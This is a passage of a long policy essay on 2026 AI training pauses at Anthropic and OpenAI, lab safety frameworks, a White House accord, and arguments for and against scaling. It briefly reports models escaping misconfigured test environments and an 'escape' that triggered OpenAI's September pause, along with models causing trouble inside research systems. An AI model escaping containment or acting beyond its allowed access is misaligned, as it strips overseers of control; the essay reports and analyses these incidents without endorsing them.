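StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether it might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. A third pointed to sacrifices beyond the delay, including Anthropic's transfer of a significant number of researchers from improving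 capabilities to alignment and safety.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a lab that has just finished a large pretraining run has plenty of other work for its chips. An outsider would need to see the schedule from before the decision to tell a real delay from a convenient one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They could tell whether a delay was real if their access covers planning documents and chip use.

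Anthropic may also have paused some training earlier in the year. 北京商报 reports that, after its models got out of misconfigured environments in outside security tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some RL environments and paused nonessential training. The newspaper cites no source for the pause and doesn't say how long it lasted, so its report is much weaker evidence than the announced delay.

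### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced that each time it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei calls the rule experimental and presents it as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

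The rule does not restrict training itself. As described, it also allows Anthropic to use the new model immediately for alignment and security work and to continue capability research with older models. As long as the rule is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

The research time lost to the wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it would let the company do capability research 20% faster than its predecessor, using the old model for another 14 days would set the research back by a little over two days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Reuters contrasted this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. On the same assumption, the longer wait would set the research back by 10 to 15 days.

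The effect would grow if models started to do most of the research. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set research back by a week and the 90-day wait by about six weeks. If a lab produced a new frontier model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean it always did its capability research with a model at least one generation old.

### What would oblige a lab to stop

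Labs' published safety frameworks distinguish between stopping a release and stopping training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI can't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. When a model reaches the Critical level, safeguards must also be sufficient during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so a Critical rating can delay development as well as release.

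Astra triggered the Critical rule, although OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that the model met the threshold. OpenAI didn't stop all work on it. It allowed the training and evaluation jobs that met its strictest security requirements and held back the rest. The resulting partial halt ended job by job as engineers upgraded the systems.

OpenAI's leaders judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. They can approve or reject recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the process. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A lab that fears falling behind could use such a provision to justify relaxing its rules when they most hinder it from competing.

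OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework already had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, which thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework to cover training more fully. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with laws in the European Union and California, but it mainly covers models already in use outside the company. For models still in training, OpenAI relies chiefly on rules it wrote for itself and can change.

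The idea of a conditional halt has been common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other developers, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable protections are ready. METR cautions that each policy takes its own approach. The comparison also predates the events of 2026, and labs revise these policies, so it may not reflect what Anthropic or Google DeepMind would now have to do.

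Amodei's condition for stopping is broader. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is a very high bar, and the November delay didn't depend on it. An escape, not a capability threshold, triggered OpenAI's September pause. Of the year's three announced halts, only the August one was clearly linked to a published threshold, and even then the break-in came first.

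A lab can withhold a model from release without pausing training. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such a decision protects customers and the public from a flawed product, but it does little about the risk in the July and September incidents, when models caused trouble from inside the company's own research systems.

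### The White House Accord

On September 29, two days before OpenAI resumed training, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external auditors. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

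None of the commitments in these accounts is to stop or delay a training run. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

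The promised audits could still make future pauses easier to verify. An auditor who can see which jobs are running on a lab's chips can check whether a run has stopped, when it restarted and whether the promised safeguards were ready. The lab would have to include its training systems in the audit and let the auditor publish the findings.

### How much the halts slowed training

In August, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the models closest to release, and for longer on the largest planned run. The September pause lasted 11 days but covered more kinds of work, and OpenAI also abandoned a run. The two pauses total 25 days, which probably understates the disruption, because some jobs had stopped in July and others stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

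Anthropic's delay is longer and is the only one of the three that clearly affects pretraining. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI found, the largest training runs grow by about 20% over a six-week delay, which is small compared with the tenfold increases that labs think in.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the top American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic led a Chinese competitor by six months, a six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of that lead. If it led by a year, the delay would use up about an eighth. But Anthropic loses that much only if the delay pushes back its next model's release by the full six weeks. It can use the time to prepare the data, run small experiments and give existing models more RL, and some of that work may shorten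 the later stages.

These figures measure how long work stopped. We can't tell from them how much later the resulting models will arrive, because no lab has published the schedule it would have followed without a halt. My best estimate from the evidence is a delay of weeks for each company, and nothing in the evidence points to a delay of many months.

Monitoring may slow OpenAI down more in the long run than either pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. RL uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt every task. A ten-week job made up entirely of monitored inference would take twelve weeks if OpenAI gave it no extra chips. The real slowdown is smaller, because training also includes parameter updates, which aren't inference, but it recurs in every run.

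## The case for continuing to train larger models

Supporters of training larger models usually believe that the models will be more capable and that someone will be worse off if labs wait. They base the first belief on the history of AI research and an argument about what it takes to predict text, and the second on arguments about medicine, competition, safety research and money.

### Why more computation should keep paying off

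Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. In his account, researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but progress then leveled off, and a cruder method that could use more computation outperformed their programs.

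The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to design methods as if the amount available were fixed.

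Sutton's essay is about AI research in general. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the case for scaling language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI described GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, training larger networks on broad enough data will produce more sophisticated behavior, because that behavior is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Researchers would not have to design separate parts for reasoning or planning.

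Learning to predict text can teach a model more than language. A model first learns simple patterns, such as which words are common, and then spelling and grammar. After that, most of the errors it can still fix occur where the next word depends on more than these patterns. Completing "17 × 24 =" takes arithmetic, and predicting a character's reply takes some idea of what that character knows and wants. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel. In his view, a model that predicts well enough must understand the reality that produced the text.

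The argument that predicting text well enough requires modeling the world behind it depends heavily on what counts as "well enough", because a model can also lower its loss by memorizing. A small experiment gives the argument some support. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second network to identify what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. The second network was wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with about 26% when the first was untrained. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new position. So a network can learn to model what produced its data just by predicting that data. But Othello has simple rules and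 its moves determine the board exactly, which makes it much easier to model than the world behind most writing.

### How a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

The predicted drop in loss of about 0.05 from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP is an average, so it can include large changes on a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular skill, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0022. About 20 such improvements would add up to a drop of 0.05. Slightly better guesses at common words could also account for the entire drop, and we couldn't tell which had happened from the average alone.

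Small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase a model's success on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used similar reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. That is a good reason to doubt that abilities appear suddenly, but the jump is still real for someone who needs the whole task done.

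GPT-3 was the first famous example supporting the scaling hypothesis. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that a version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, almost always did. OpenAI had trained both models to predict text and had not trained them specifically to do arithmetic.

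### Who holds this view now

Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, and Altman saw no sign of a limit to what a lab could usefully spend. When Google released Gemini 3 that November, Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the project, wrote that the improvement over the previous version was as big as any they had seen, with "no walls in sight".

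Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026; discussed in Kahn 2026) that AI's cognitive capabilities had shown a "smooth, unyielding increase", even as the public swung between excitement and talk of AI hitting a wall. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said that AI was just a few years from amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Pachocki and Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, also still expect scaling to work.

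These people have seen the unpublished results, so their agreement counts as some evidence, but they also work for companies that need investors to believe them. Most of their claims are also about more than larger pretraining runs. Altman's "resources" include the computation used to run a model, and Vinyals credited better pretraining and post-training methods, not size alone. Someone could accept everything they said and still doubt that the next tenfold increase in pretraining is the best use of a lab's chips.

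Sutton himself does not think that language models embody his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. If he is right, they will lose out in the same way as the earlier methods he described in 2019, which also relied on human knowledge.

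### The benefits lost by waiting

The most humane reason to train larger models soon, rather than eventually, is that people are dying of diseases that better AI might cure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. If AI is going to cure cancer, which kills roughly 10 million people a year, bringing the cure forward by six weeks would save more than a million lives.

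That figure assumes that a six-week delay in training delays the cure by six weeks. It may not, because a new drug also has to go through trials, which take years and don't get much shorter when a model improves. A delay in training does more harm if researchers lack a good enough model than if they lack laboratories and patients.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some advance of this kind. In a simple version of his model, people have about 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely and stops aging. Developing it is then better for them than never developing it if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the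 probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any p below about 97%.

But a lab is choosing between training a model now and training it later, and for that choice the same reasoning gives a very different answer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and a six-week delay if it lowers the risk by about 0.1 points. People who expect safety work to make that much difference can use the benefits of AI as a reason to wait. For many settings of his model, Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei also combines the two positions, asking labs to slow down in the same essay in which he promises the cures.

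### The risk of handing the lead to a rival

If one lab stops and the others don't, the others will still build the model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He added that this shouldn't mean releasing unsafe products, as Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so Huang has an obvious interest in their buying more. A few weeks before calling for speed, however, he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

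Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the argument against Amodei's September proposal, which included coordination with other companies and with China. The objection applies more directly to the training delay Anthropic announced in November, because the company didn't wait for anyone else to agree. Amodei shares the underlying worry, and one of his reasons for rejecting a general pause is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

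How much a lab gives up by delaying depends on its lead and on what its rivals do. If it is L weeks ahead, delays by d weeks, and its closest rival delays by w weeks, its new lead is L − d + w. A lab that is four weeks ahead and delays for six ends up two weeks behind if the rival doesn't delay, but one week ahead if the rival delays for three. A four-week lead would not be unusually small. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it thinks it can control.

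The calculation leaves out how each model helps build the next one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Where that effect is strong, a rival's two-week lead may grow.

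One argument for continuing to train larger models is that rivals might not wait for a lab that pauses. OpenAI had already paused twice when Anthropic announced its delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. That suggests some rivals would join a coordinated slowdown, but neither man promised to hold back a run because Anthropic had, and the leading American labs can't make commitments for Chinese developers.

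A lab that considers itself more careful than its competitors has an extra reason to stay ahead of them. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract recruits and customers. He says this works better from first place, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's models push its competitors to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. This criticism is fair, given what Amodei admits. His argument supports staying close to the front, which a lab can do without starting every run as early as possible.

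The rivalry argument is that each lab should keep going because the others will, so it loses most of its force if they all agree to stop and can check on one another. A government can also protect a lead by slowing its rival down, as Amodei hopes to do with export controls on chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. But he accepts the rivalry argument as a fallback, and would resume development as slowly as possible without losing if China proved determined to race whatever happened.

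### Safety research needs models to study

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who never work with such systems may be unable to study them. Some safety methods also work only with a capable model. In one Anthropic method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, which a weak model does badly. Amodei adds that capable models are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

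This is a good reason to have some frontier models, but it doesn't show that researchers need each new one as soon as a lab can train it. If they take a year to understand how a model behaves and the lab replaces it every four months, they fall further behind with each release. A larger model helps them most when they have run out of useful work on the current one, or when the problem they want to study doesn't occur in it yet. A lab that uses this argument to justify training a larger model should be able to say which problem the model would help researchers study.

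A lab that trains a larger model should also be willing to use it mainly for safety. Anthropic's 14-day rule already separates safety work on a new model from research on more capable successors. Safety researchers can also study a model that the lab doesn't sell, though such a model brings in no money from new customers. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.

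### Earning back the money

A lab that has committed to buying computing capacity needs a profitable use for it. In *Three Observations*, Altman argued that steady gains in intelligence bring such rapidly growing economic value that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. In a 2025 conversation with John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Amodei gave a hypothetical example of how this works for a single lab. The lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on the model after that.

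Every model in the example brings in twice what it cost to train, yet the lab loses $0.8 billion in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025 because it is also paying to train the next model, which costs ten times as much as the last. If it stopped there and its last model earned the same return as the others, it would take in $20 billion in 2026 with no training bill. The lab would look very profitable until customers moved to a rival's newer model. The financial reason to keep training is therefore mainly competition. Past spending isn't itself a reason, since the lab can't get it back either way and the chips have other uses.

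Some commentators think financial pressure instead favors slowing down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions in a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that the labs may be sincere about pacing but would also benefit from time to deal with the "overhangs" that advancing models have created.

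Anthropic's investors showed no sign of regarding a six-week training delay as a serious threat to their money. The company began trading on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It announced the delay 11 days later. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei's essay gave investors other things to react to. They might also feel differently about a delay long enough for customers to leave.

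## The case that scale alone will not reach general intelligence

Ilya Sutskever, whose detective-novel example supports the case for scaling, now thinks that scaling is no longer enough. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he called the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research. He and most other critics of scaling accept that larger models will be better than smaller ones, but they doubt that larger models built the same way will match people across nearly all intellectual work.

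The mildest version of this claim is that more pretraining alone won't produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Labs already act on it by training their leading models heavily with reinforcement learning (RL) and letting them reason at length. According to posts on Twitter, Sutskever said that labs were by then spending more compute on RL than on pretraining. A stronger version is that the current combination of pretraining, RL and inference compute won't produce AGI however far labs scale it. The strongest is that no neural network trained this way ever could. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) comes close to that position, calling deep neural networks "poor candidates for any AGI to arise".

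Evidence for the mildest version of the claim that scale alone will not reach general intelligence doesn't establish the stronger versions. For example, the results of pretraining GPT-4.5 disappointed people, but OpenAI then got a better model by adding reinforcement learning.

The critics also disagree about what general intelligence is. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper, treats the term as so contested that it tabulates other people's definitions instead of offering its own. The choice of definition affects how people judge models. Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any job can watch a model do many jobs well and still think it lacks that ability.

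### Weak generalization

Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalize far worse than people. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second. When asked to fix the second bug, it brings back the first. Yet the same model may do very well on hard programming tests.

Sutskever suspects that the choice of RL tasks explains part of this. Labs pretrained on all the text they could get, so they had little to choose. For RL they have to pick the tasks, and researchers who want a good score at launch may take ideas from the tests. That would matter little if skills carried over easily from one task to another. Sutskever compares a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who gets very good after 100 hours. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that today's models are like the first.

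Sutskever says a human being is not an AGI by the usual definition, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to acquire it. He wants to build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He thinks more of the present training would add skills but not this ability to learn. He expects a model with 100 times the scale to be different, but not to transform everything.

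Sutskever rejects the whole present method but not neural networks. When Patel doubted that a network could learn to judge its progress partway through a long task, he called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". He believes that a better way of learning exists because people have one, but he wouldn't describe his ideas about it, so outsiders can't assess them. He also has to fund his company, Safe Superintelligence. It had raised $3 billion, much less than the largest labs, so its investors have to believe that good ideas can make up for a smaller cluster. He pointed out that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after it had kept working as it was scaled up, and Sutskever agreed.

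### How much data models need

Models need far more examples than people do. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. At 1.4 tokens per word, 100 million words is 140 million tokens, so Kimi K2 received about 110,000 times as much.

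The model also learned much more than any child, including several languages and a good part of what people have put on the internet. Sutskever grants that a teenager knows much less, but thinks the teenager's knowledge is deeper and that a teenager wouldn't make the mistakes models make.

Sutskever argues that people learn from few examples because they have a better general method of learning than current models. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and he considers those skills too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them.

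Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, counts the data differently. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. The total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly twice as much as Kimi K2's training text if each token takes four bytes. On this count, the child has had plenty of data, and labs are using the wrong kind. If LeCun is right, labs should train on video and other sensory data, but if Sutskever is right, they need a better learning method and video will help less. People who are blind from birth learn language and reasoning well without this visual data, which seems to favor Sutskever on this point.

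### Predicting text without a model of the world

LeCun's wider argument, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is that an intelligent system needs a world model so that it can predict the results of different actions before choosing one. Text is a poor source for such a model because writers leave out what every reader knows. Few people write, for example, that pushing a table also moves the cup on it.

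He avoids the term "general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence quite specialized. His goal is human-level AI that understands the physical world, remembers, reasons and plans. He predicts that language models will do these things only in a primitive way, however large they get.

LeCun has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong because small error rates compound, as they do in long tasks. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes out right 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens 0.7% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake and try another approach. When a model can do this, a longer answer may be more reliable than a short one.

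LeCun's remedy is still a neural network, but one that would learn from video by predicting a simplified description of what comes next, rather than every pixel. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that works on world models. Other researchers doubt that video is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field in March 2025. Its chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that a system can't learn how to act from video any more than from text, and has to try things itself (AAAI, 2025).

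### Goals and experience

Richard Sutton thinks that trying things is essential to learning. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models have no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world. They learn what a person would say in a situation rather than what will happen next. If a user reacts unexpectedly, the model doesn't adjust its weights, so it learns nothing lasting from the reaction.

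Patel objected that RL gives a model the goal of solving a mathematics problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, since a computer can work out the consequences of each step, but a system acting in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. Programming falls in between. During RL, a model can run its program, see it fail and get a lower score, which is much closer to experience than Sutton's description suggests.

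A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong post, objected to Sutton's definition of intelligence on the grounds that bacteria have goals, such as finding food, but aren't intelligent. Sutton could answer that bacteria achieve very few goals and do little computation, but then intelligence would depend on a system's range of abilities as well as on whether it has a goal.

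Sutton also argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, because each job involves particular people with their own preferences. This is one of his reasons for expecting systems that learn from experience to win out.

He still held this view in 2026, after founding a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also called synthetic data, which labs generate to supplement human text, a big mistake, because any program that produces it is tiny compared with the real world. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. People who don't know how to fly a drone by echolocation, for example, can't tell what data would teach that skill.

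Updating a model after every experience can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed want to give every weight its own learning rate, so that a new example greatly changes only a few, and to keep adding units with random starting weights. Sutton helped test the second idea in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Adding fresh units kept the network able to learn.

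This is good evidence of a weakness in ordinary training, but the networks were tiny compared with a frontier language model. Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two ideas in the next couple of years. Javed thinks labs would have to train a new model from scratch to use them. He objects to stopping the learning when people start using the model, but not to pretraining or neural networks themselves.

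### Reliable abstraction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reliably learn abstract rules. In an experiment he describes in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. He then gave it 1111. A person would answer 1111, but the network answered 1110. Each output digit had its own connections, and the last digit had always been 0 in training. The network had learned to give the right answers for even numbers without learning the rule that the output equals the input.

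Marcus defines general intelligence as flexible intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. His 2022 tests for it included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. He expects larger models to keep making elementary mistakes on problems unlike those in their training data, even while they do well on familiar ones. The copying experiment can't settle whether he is right about modern models, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, which makes it easier to carry a rule from one position to another.

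Of the five critics, Marcus is nearest to the strongest claim. He would keep neural networks but combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, gives an example in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. Labs already let models use calculators and run code, so if one of these combinations reached general intelligence, Marcus and a lab could both claim to have been right, he about symbols and the lab about its present method.

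### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's (2025) doubts came from trying to use the models. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. The bigger problem was that they didn't improve with practice the way his human editors had.

He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions would enable a beginner to play Charlie Parker. By his standard, an AI would have the missing ability if it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person can. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

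Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more data on each job. At the time, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by 2032. He saw no obvious way to fit this kind of learning into existing models, but he did not argue that neural networks were incapable of it. He expected the value of models to jump once somebody solved the problem, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

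### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared these doubts. In a survey for the AAAI report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The wording covers more than pretraining, so a skeptical answer fits the claim that current methods as a whole are not enough. It fits the strongest claim less well, because someone could give the same answer while expecting a new way of training neural networks to succeed.

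The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered the ones on embodied AI, so the 76% may also be a share of only some of the 475.

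The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, overstates the survey's findings. The respondents were volunteers from one society's community, and the question wasn't limited to language models. Many also favored the older symbolic tradition. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

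Most respondents had less access to unpublished results than the heads of labs, but also less reason to please investors. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The result is a useful record of what these researchers thought then, but their views may have changed since.

### Could the present method supply what is missing?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in a comment on Patel's essay that labs can train models on whatever tasks the models still do badly. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt sees both as differences of degree, and models were improving at both.

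Teaching a model inefficiently can also make sense for a lab, because the lab has to do it only once. Suppose a person needs 100 hours to learn a skill and a model needs 100,000. Training 10,000 people would take a million hours, ten times as long as training the model, which the lab can then copy. This works for skills that many customers need, but not for the habits of one office, which a single new employee could learn in 100 hours. Javed makes a similar complaint about the coding company Cursor, which updates a model's weights from use, but in large batches that combine many customers' data. He wants to teach his own copy something specific.

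For knowledge of that kind, the usual proposal is to combine stored notes with a long context window (the text a model can take into account at once). Patel saw this work within a session, when the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improved after he rewrote a bad one. But an employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 2.5 million words, or 3.5 million tokens, in six months. A model with a million-token window would have to summarize most of that or look it up. Patel found that Anthropic's coding tool sometimes undid an improvement after summarizing a session, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better notes would fix that, but they would help less with a skill like playing the saxophone, which is hard to put into words. The proposal is therefore most convincing for office work that people already do largely in writing.

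Patel later answered Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described learning by imitation as RL in which each episode lasts one token, and argued that it gives a model a base for learning from experience. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but weren't a dead end for civilization. He expected language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants.

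Finding a better learning method would also make large clusters more valuable. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation, and he expected labs to soon do training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much. He argued that if a lab could match the best human learners using about as much computation as a brain, the chips it already had would be enough for AI far beyond human ability.

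## The case for slowing down and the case for stopping

Most people who want labs to slow down or stop expect AI to keep getting more capable, which worries them because they think the work of making models safe has fallen behind. Some favor pacing, which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Others want labs to halt and resume only after somebody has shown that the next step is safe.

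*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as speeding up AI development when security and institutions can cope and slowing it down when they can't. Leicht prefers pacing to a pause, but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Supporters can therefore claim benefits pacing wouldn't bring, and opponents can attack measures nobody has proposed.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

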